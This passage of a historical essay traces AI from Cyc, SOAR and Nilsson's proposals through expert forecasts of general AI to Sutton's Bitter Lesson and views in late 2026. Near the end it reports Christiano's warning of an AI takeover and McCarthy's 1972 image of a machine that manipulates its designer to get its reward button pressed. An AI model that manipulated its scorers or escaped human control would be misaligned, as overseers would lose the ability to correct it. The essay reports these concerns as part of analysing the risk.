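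Connecting one sentence to the next could require even more unstated knowledge. McCarthy had suggested the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To infer this, Cyc needed to represent that people live for one continuous stretch of time, that they react only to events they know about, and that news of famous people spreads, especially to their old enemies. To explain why such news spreads, the team had to add knowledge about curiosity and the wish to seem important.

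A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and colleagues assumed that one person could encode a paragraph a day, so the whole encyclopedia would take 150 person-years at 200 days a year. In 1985 a typical article required dozens of new common-sense frames. For the plan to work, that number had to fall sharply, and they guessed that after the first few thousand articles it would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. They said that if it never settled, that would be an interesting finding about common sense. By 1989 Lenat was reporting that each new fact took less and less work to enter, though he gave no figures.

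### Smith's objections

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith criticized the plan at length in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions about intelligence to detailed engineering, without working out what knowledge, meaning and reasoning are. He also thought they were wrong to treat knowledge as a stock of explicit statements. He argued that a statement's meaning depends partly on the situation and on how someone uses it. For example, "The shop is closed now" means something different depending on when someone says it. He also held that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents.

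In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum had already answered critics who wanted more theory first. They thought intelligence was so poorly understood that researchers would learn more by building large programs and being surprised by the results. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories, but it does not fully answer Smith, because a large project can fail without showing which of its assumptions was wrong. The philosopher Copeland, in *CYC*, a case study of the project, nevertheless called it the severest test yet of the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence. Instead of giving Cyc senses or a body, Lenat and Feigenbaum planned to describe seeing, moving and feeling in enough detail for the program to reason about people who did those things.

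Cyc's later history supports part of Smith's case. In 1995 Lenat wrote that his team had at first stripped its statements of context as far as possible and put them all in one pool. This caused trouble because even obvious truths have exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness they can see neither. The team eventually assigned every statement to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. The change conceded that context mattered a great deal, but Cyc still represented each context with more explicit statements and did not act in the world.

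### The crossover that did not come

Lenat (1995), in a progress report also called *CYC*, described other changes to the project. Cyc had originally attached a numerical certainty to each statement, much as MYCIN did. This became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so the team dropped most of the numbers and had the program compare arguments for and against a conclusion. The team also found frames too limited for statements such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", and moved to a form of logic closer to what McCarthy had recommended. The team had to spend a lot of effort on how to represent knowledge and reason with it, although Lenat and Feigenbaum had suggested in 1987 that knowledge was the only serious obstacle because researchers already understood reasoning well enough.

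The joke date had passed more than a year earlier, and Lenat now said only that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point". Most of the many possible uses he listed were still plans. One working prototype checked databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee recorded as hired before he was born.

| Year | Size of the knowledge base | Effort | Crossover to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
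| 1987 (plan) | Under 1 million frames | About 200 person-years | After about a decade |
| 1989 | 500,000 entries, with about 50 million expected by the end of 1994 | Not given | About the end of 1994 |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms written by hand | About 100 person-years | Still approaching |
| 2025 | About 30 million rules | About 2,000 person-years | Not reached |

The sizes are not strictly comparable because the unit kept changing. Lenat called the exact number of statements a "red herring". Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single rule that people in one occupation are rarely in another replaced about a million separate statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". Size was therefore a poor measure, but outsiders had little else by which to judge whether the crossover was near.

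In 1995 Lenat's team could still defend Cyc by saying that it had put in only half of the planned effort, but later it could not. The figures for 2025 come from Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, which also puts the project's cost at $200 million. The work had therefore taken ten times the labor and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned for the first stage, and Cyc had still not reached the second.

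Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported that Lucid, a company formed to sell Cyc, was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request like "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a kind of heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it had selected each patient. Lucid had to add new information to Cyc for this job, more than twenty years after Cyc was supposed to start learning mostly on its own.

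Lenat died on 31 August 2023. According to Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*, he hoped that future systems would combine Cyc with large language models. Liu concludes of Cyc that there is "no evidence of its general intelligence", and partly blames the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s. That secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how well Cyc works, but Cycorp would have had good reason to show people if Cyc had begun to learn broadly from texts.

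Dhar thinks Cyc fell short because human interaction draws on too much unstated knowledge for anyone to write down. This counts against the estimate of a million frames and against hand entry as a practical method more than it counts against the breadth hypothesis. Large language models have since acquired broad knowledge from text without a hand-built base, so Lenat was probably wrong that people had to enter so much of it first. Some researchers still want an explicit knowledge base. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), a proposal with more than thirty authors, says the goal of a comprehensive resource like Cyc "still persists in AI."

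## The return of general AI as a goal and a subject of forecasts

Other researchers besides Lenat and Feigenbaum still wanted general intelligence in the 1980s. A minority kept building or proposing general programs, usually without saying when they expected to succeed. Forecasts with specific dates became more common from the 1990s, mostly from people outside the research mainstream, and surveys of experts resumed in 2005. Some of these researchers and forecasters were explicitly responding to the events of the 1970s, while the views of others only resemble older ones.

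### A general program after GPS

In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) doubted that the turn to knowledge had been the paradigm change that Goldstein and Papert announced. Researchers had certainly put much more domain knowledge into their programs, but heuristic search kept reappearing in them. Where it did not, he wrote, the problems were extremely easy relative to the knowledge the program had. R1 fits this description, since it had thousands of rules about computer parts and rarely needed to search. But Newell's claim is hard to refute, because almost any problem looks easy once a program knows enough.

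Newell thought an intelligent program needs two kinds of search. It searches for a solution among possibilities that multiply at each step, and it searches its memory for knowledge to guide the first search. The second kind can be fast because a designer can organize the memory for quick retrieval. He concluded that the field had broadened to include both.

Newell also told the history in an unusual order. By his account, most early programs each took on one hard task, such as chess or proving theorems. Generality became a major concern only in the mid-1960s, when researchers turned to small puzzles about everyday reasoning, such as how a monkey can reach some bananas. By 1975 they had moved on to large practical problems. GPS, which Newell had helped build, does not fit this order well, but he was right that most of the famous early programs did only one thing. He added that such shifts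 in interest "rarely shut off alternative emphases entirely."

Newell's own work was an example. In the early 1980s he and two of his doctoral students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began building SOAR, the successor to GPS. According to Nilsson (2010), they hoped it would eventually serve as a basis for both human and artificial cognition. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), Laird and Rosenbloom's memorial to Newell, describes his whole career as the pursuit of a single question, the nature of the mind. Because a person uses the same mind for chess and for chemistry, that question gave him a reason to value generality that the builders of expert systems did not have.

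SOAR solves every task by looking for a desired state in a problem space, which consists of possible states and the operators that change one into another. Rules in its long-term memory propose what to do when their conditions match the current situation. In the eight-puzzle, for example, when the rows are 2 8 3, 1 6 4 and 7 _ 5, SOAR can slide the 6, the 7 or the 5 into the empty cell. If no rule favors one of these moves, SOAR treats the choice as a new problem with its own problem space. There it can try each move before committing to one and count the tiles out of place. Sliding the 6 leaves the fewest, so SOAR returns to the original puzzle and makes that move.

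GPS could set up a subgoal to make an action possible, such as getting a battery so that Sammy could drive. SOAR could set up a subgoal for any kind of difficulty, including being unable to choose an action. It then stored the result as a new rule, which let it choose immediately the next time. Its builders called this chunking. Chunking resembles the DENDRAL group's compile mode, except that SOAR compiled its own experience. It therefore offered a way for a general system to become powerful with practice.

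However, in 1988 Newell and another student, Milind Tambe, found that some chunks took so long to match against the current situation that learning them slowed the program down. People also still had to supply the states and operators for each new task. Nilsson lists applications that range from toy puzzles to robot control and configuring computers, which had been R1's job. One version, TacAir-SOAR, played the part of a fighter pilot in simulated training exercises. This range shows that one set of mechanisms could support many specialized programs, but not that one program could do all their tasks, because each needed its own knowledge. SOAR's developers had released nine main versions by 2008 and still aimed at the full range of tasks expected of an intelligent agent, a goal Nilsson called "a tall order".

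### Programs that use other programs

Nilsson, whose group had built Shakey, also kept arguing for general programs. In his 1983 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, he proposed a project to develop a "computer individual" that would have a continuing existence, whereas an expert system answers one request and stops. Companies were rushing to buy expert systems at the time, and his proposal had little visible effect on what they bought.

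Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) describes how AI's main goal was once to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of people, but the emphasis then moved to "performance programs", which were competent only in particular areas of expertise. Muehlhauser quotes Nilsson as dating the change to the 1970s and giving as one reason that building general systems was "very hard." Nilsson thought another transition was beginning, toward general programs that "will use specialized performance programs as tools, much like humans do."

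Nilsson called such programs "habile", meaning that they could learn to use tools. An accountant does not need to be good at long division if she can learn to use a spreadsheet and can tell when its answer must be wrong. Likewise, a habile program given a medical problem might consult MYCIN, but it would need enough common sense not to tell MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a man. The DENDRAL group had considered a big switch that chose among specialist programs. Nilsson wanted a program that could also learn to use tools its designers had not planned for.

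Nilsson described the 1970s shift and built his proposal on it, so in this case its influence is documented. He did not treat the shift as a reason to give up on general AI. If anything, two decades of specialized programs had given a general program more tools to use.

The transition Nilsson announced was slow to arrive. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) still said that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea for most current AI research." In the 2020s, developers built language models that run programs, search the web and call calculators, which looks a lot like what Nilsson described. But the resemblance is poor evidence that he influenced them, because they had an obvious practical reason to add these tools. Early language models were bad at arithmetic and knew nothing of recent events.

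Some researchers rejected the goal of general AI. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, pointed out that programs already outperformed people in many areas and that airplanes fly without imitating birds. They also saw little need to automate human thought when there was no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that employers would always want something cheaper than a human worker, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it. His economic argument is the stronger one, because employers have to pay workers even when there are plenty of them.

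In 2005 Nilsson proposed measuring progress by an "employment test", the fraction of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This test gives human-level AI a fairly clear meaning and allows for partial success. Nilsson predicted only that human-level AI would probably arrive "sometime in this century." He thought the way to reach it was to solve a series of increasingly difficult problems. As early steps, he endorsed the roboticist Rodney Brooks's list of goals, which were machines with the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Like Minsky and Papert in 1971, Brooks used a child as the standard, whereas Feigenbaum had used a specialist.

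### Why general AI needed its own name

By the 1990s, working on AI no longer implied trying to build a general intelligence. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe systems that could rival the human brain and do essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a person. The phrase caught on only after about 2002, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a title for a collection of essays.

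Goertzel later chaired an institute that sponsored conferences on the subject. In a passage that Nilsson quotes, the institute explained that it used the term "to stress the 'general' nature of the desired capabilities", in contrast with the very specialized capabilities that most mainstream work dealt with. The word "general" would have been unnecessary in 1956. Its addition suggests that, at least for these researchers, "AI" alone had come to mean programs that did one thing.

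Müller and Bostrom describe people who attended these conferences as committed to the view that research should now "return" to general intelligence. The word shows that the AGI movement saw itself as reviving an older goal. It is less clear that the movement was reacting to the 1970s in particular, because by 2002 mainstream AI included much work on machine learning, vision and planning that was as specialized as expert systems but had a different history.

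The group was small. Two linked AGI conferences at Oxford in December 2012 drew 111 people in total. Müller and Bostrom, who helped organize them, avoided both "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" in a survey they ran at the time because either term would have associated their questions with one group. Within fifteen years, "artificial general intelligence" has gone from a minority's label to a term in the title of a RAND report on national policy.

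### Forecasts from outside the field

Most of the people who first resumed predicting dates for general AI were not AI researchers. Many of the 1990s futurists in the collection that Muehlhauser examined met on email lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed how technology might transform human beings and whether progress might suddenly accelerate. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted a superhuman intelligence by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the "singularity", when machines would rapidly improve themselves, in 2045. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the designer of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

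Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in technology, much as Moravec had extrapolated the falling price of transistors. Vinge's idea of machines that design still better machines goes back at least to I. J. Good. Kurzweil's and Vinge's forecasts therefore resemble Good's and Moravec's more than anything from the expert-systems industry. Outsiders may have given dates partly because they had not made earlier promises that failed, but Moravec, who had worked in Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, was just as willing to give dates.

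Another large part of the collection comes from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He interviewed AI researchers, including Nilsson and Legg, as well as a mathematician, a historian and others. Most gave a date because he asked for one, so their answers are not evidence that experts had become more eager to make forecasts.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, told members of the Canadian parliament that for most of his career, human extinction from AI was a taboo subject, and researchers feared that discussing it would damage their careers. He said he had realized in 2012 that deep learning might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He entered the field partly to learn what experts thought of the danger, and found that almost nobody was thinking about it. His testimony is direct evidence of social pressure, but it concerns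 talk of extinction rather than forecasts of when general AI would arrive, and the taboo could have had many causes besides memories of overpromising.

### What experts said when someone asked

The first of the new surveys with a large audience took place in 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 summer workshop there. The audience, which included every surviving participant of that workshop as well as graduate students paid by DARPA, answered multiple-choice questions. Asked when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning, 41 percent chose more than 50 years and another 41 percent chose never. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the results, which the organizers had never published.

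In Michie's 1972 survey, only 42 percent of respondents expected to wait more than 50 years for a machine with adult human intelligence. Comparing that figure with the Dartmouth result may exaggerate how much more pessimistic experts had become, because "every aspect" of human intelligence is a stricter standard and Michie apparently did not offer "never" as a choice. The Dartmouth audience was much more hopeful about a related question. About half of those who answered it thought that within 50 years people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, while only 19 percent expected such a machine in that time. Fewer people answered the question about understanding, and understanding might come before building, but the difference suggests that wording mattered a lot.

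Later surveys mostly asked for the year by which human-level AI, or something close to it, would have an even chance of existing:

| Year of survey | Who answered | What they were dating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 participants at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 participants at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
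| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The first two are very small, and people who attend a conference on general AI are likely to take it seriously. The 2009 group also expected a machine to pass a third-grade exam by 2030 and to do Nobel-quality research by 2045, only five years after passing the Turing test.

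Müller and Bostrom tried to do better by sending their questions to four groups: people at a philosophy conference, people at the Oxford AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They asked about a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human." About 31 percent replied. The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42 percent of the answers. This bias had a limited effect, since the AGI group's median forecast was 2040 and the other three were between 2048 and 2050. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors answered and the views of the other 71 are unknown.

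They also asked which kinds of research would contribute most. Integrated cognitive architectures, the family to which SOAR belongs, were chosen by 42 percent of respondents, artificial neural networks by 40 percent, and logic-based systems, which include Cyc, by 21 percent. Neural networks were one of several favorites just before they came to dominate the field. The median date could still prove right, but many respondents evidently did not foresee how researchers would make progress.

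Müller and Bostrom cited the field's history as a reason for caution. They wrote that AI had moved quickly from its founding vision to "grand promises", called 1972 and 1973 "turning years", and warned that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and that people tend to answer "in 25 years or so" whenever they are asked. The median forecast in their own survey was 27 years away. The respondents may have had the same history in mind, but the questionnaire did not ask for their reasons.

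### A survey that moved thirteen years in one

The newest large survey is from 2023, and Grace and colleagues published it in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its median forecast was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median of 2060 in a similar 2022 survey. The obvious explanation is the progress in language models between the two surveys, including the release of ChatGPT.

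Respondents gave much later dates when Grace's team asked about occupations instead of tasks. Their median forecast for the full automation of labor was 2116, 48 years earlier than the previous year's median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, attributes the difference to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. That is doubtful, because Grace's team told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The 69-year difference between answers to two nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when either milestone would be reached.

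Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. The models are a more elaborate version of what Moravec did in the 1970s, and use trends in hardware, investment and the computing power that goes into training. Forecasts from all these methods have moved toward earlier dates over the past five years, and Sarma's group considers this shared shift stronger evidence than a shift in any one method. However, the methods are not fully independent, since people who bet in prediction markets read the surveys and the models. The survey figures also date from 2023, and much of what AI can do in late 2026 would have surprised the respondents.

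Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasters lack old forecasts whose dates have passed, which would show how reliable their methods are. Simon, Good and Moravec did leave a few, made between 1957 and 1978. Nearly all of their deadlines have passed, and most of the forecasts failed. But they came from a few people using rough arguments, so they are better evidence that confident individuals can be badly wrong than that a survey or a market will be.

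### Sutton's lesson from the same history

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), drew a very different conclusion from the field's past. He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain.

Sutton's explanation starts with the falling price of computing. During a project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the best way to improve the program is to add what people know about the subject. This works, and the researcher finds it satisfying. Over a longer period, though, computing becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use more of it do better. Sutton named two, search and learning. Programs full of human knowledge tend to be complicated in ways that make it harder for them to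 use extra computation, so they stop improving.

Sutton's examples include chess, where Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching very deeply, which disappointed researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with learning added to search. He also cited DARPA's speech program of the 1970s, where he said statistical methods that did more computation had beaten methods based on knowledge of words and speech sounds.

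Speech recognition supports Sutton's claim less well than chess does. Harpy, the program that met DARPA's target, relied on efficient search, but its builders had filled the network it searched with human knowledge of pronunciation and grammar. The claim fits the following decades better, when researchers increasingly let programs learn speech patterns from recordings.

DENDRAL's figures show that faster computers can replace some specialist knowledge, but that search alone is not enough. In 1971 the program would have needed about 132 days to test every structure for a saturated molecule with twenty carbon atoms and one oxygen, at one second each. A computer a million times as fast would need about eleven seconds, so a modern computer could handle that molecule without the specialist rules that the group worked so hard to obtain. But the number of structures grows by a factor of about 2.5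 with each added carbon atom, so a million-fold increase in speed would extend the 132-day search to molecules with only about fifteen more carbon atoms. Sutton's argument therefore depends on learning as well as search, because a program can learn which possibilities to skip.

He cited the 1970s as a warning against building knowledge into programs, but Feigenbaum had looked at some of the same years and concluded that programs had to be rich in knowledge even if their methods were poor.

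The two views can be reconciled. A large language model can answer questions about lung disease because its training text included a great deal of medicine, and the same network trained only on cooking recipes could not. In that sense Feigenbaum was right that performance depends on knowledge. Sutton has the better argument about how to acquire it. Feigenbaum's engineers spent weeks drawing a few dozen rules out of a specialist, and Lenat's team spent about 2,000 person-years on Cyc, while a language model learns from text that people wrote for each other.

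This reconciliation weakens one part of the knowledge principle, Feigenbaum's claim that the method of inference mattered "only very secondarily". Most of the text that trained the first large language models had existed for years, but programs could not learn nearly as much from it until new network designs and far more computing power became available. The method can hardly be secondary if it determines how much knowledge a program can acquire.

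### Does generality still cost power?

Language models also allow a better test of Feigenbaum's "law of nature" from 1968, that the wider the range of problems a program can handle, the less power it has. In *BERT*, Devlin and colleagues (2018) at Google trained a network on a broad collection of text, then gave it a little extra training for each of eleven language tasks. It set a new record on all eleven. The broad training made it better at the narrow tasks, the opposite of what the law suggests. The result also counts against Feigenbaum's premise that competence in one field transfers little to another, at least among language tasks.

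BERT still needed separate training for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues tested whether a general program, OpenAI's GPT-3, could do without it. They gave GPT-3 only instructions and 32 examples for each task in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. GPT-3 averaged 71.8, above the 69.0 of a large version of BERT specially trained for the tests but well below the 89.0 of the best specially trained system. GPT-3 also used far more computation than that version of BERT and had roughly 500 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

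This fits Newell's 1969 argument, which implies that a specialized method should do more with the same resources. A dedicated chess program still plays far better than a language model many times larger. Neither Newell nor Feigenbaum could foresee how many more resources developers would have, or how much one large investment in general training would help with thousands of tasks at once. The trade-off seems to hold when resources are fixed, but it is wrong to predict from it that general programs will be weak.

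In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that general-purpose models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. By the standard Feigenbaum applied to DENDRAL, these models are experts in those areas. Their developers train them heavily on code, so part of their ability comes from specialization within a general model. This resembles the combination of specialists and a general process that the DENDRAL group proposed in 1971 and Feigenbaum later left out.

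Whether such models already count as general intelligence depends on the definition. A *Nature* commentary by four people working in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes, argues that "by reasonable standards" they do. It presents this conclusion as straightforward once people clear up some confusions and compare machines with humans fairly. The argument is plausible if general intelligence means competence across many subjects, as an ordinary person has. The models would not meet the standard in Grace's survey, which asked about machines that are better and cheaper than people at everything.

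### Views in late 2026

Some prominent researchers now expect a crisis within a few years. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and joined the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit. Two months later, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported.

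This is a warning about a danger, with a date attached, rather than a forecast of human-level AI. Christiano presumably assumes very capable machines, but not ones that can do every human job. His reason is that developers train current models by rewarding them for high scores, so a model may learn to manipulate whoever does the scoring instead of helping people. McCarthy described almost the same danger in his 1972 letter to Michie, where he imagined a machine that controls its designer to get its reward button pressed. The similarity is not evidence that Christiano got the idea from McCarthy.

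METR's measurements give some support to short timelines. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, in a little under two years.

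METR's extrapolation resembles Moravec's, but Moravec measured the speed of computers, and McCarthy could object that a fast computer is useless without the right program. METR makes an important improvement by measuring what programs accomplish. But its tasks are largely software tasks, and its longest horizons are for tasks with answers that a computer can check. Success half the time is also too unreliable for many jobs. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes described a "first-step fallacy", in which people take a simple program that works as a sign that a useful thinking machine is on the way. This is a fair criticism of programs that moved toy blocks. It applies less well to models that complete several days of skilled work, though it is still relevant to how far results in software will carry over to messier problems.

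Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasize that difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the dispute is partly about how quickly they are improving. The three call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing fast, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They disagree with people like Christiano mainly about what happens next, because they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They want governments and institutions to prepare for that.

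MYCIN and R1 provide some evidence on both sides of this question. MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists did but was never used on the wards, largely because it did not fit into how doctors and hospitals worked. Kapoor and his colleagues expect this kind of delay. Digital, however, put R1 to work within a few years of starting it, because the company had a costly problem and controlled the whole process. An AI developer that uses its own models for its own research is more like Digital than a hospital. Organizational delay also offers little protection against the danger Christiano describes, since a system that escaped human control would not depend on institutions adopting it.
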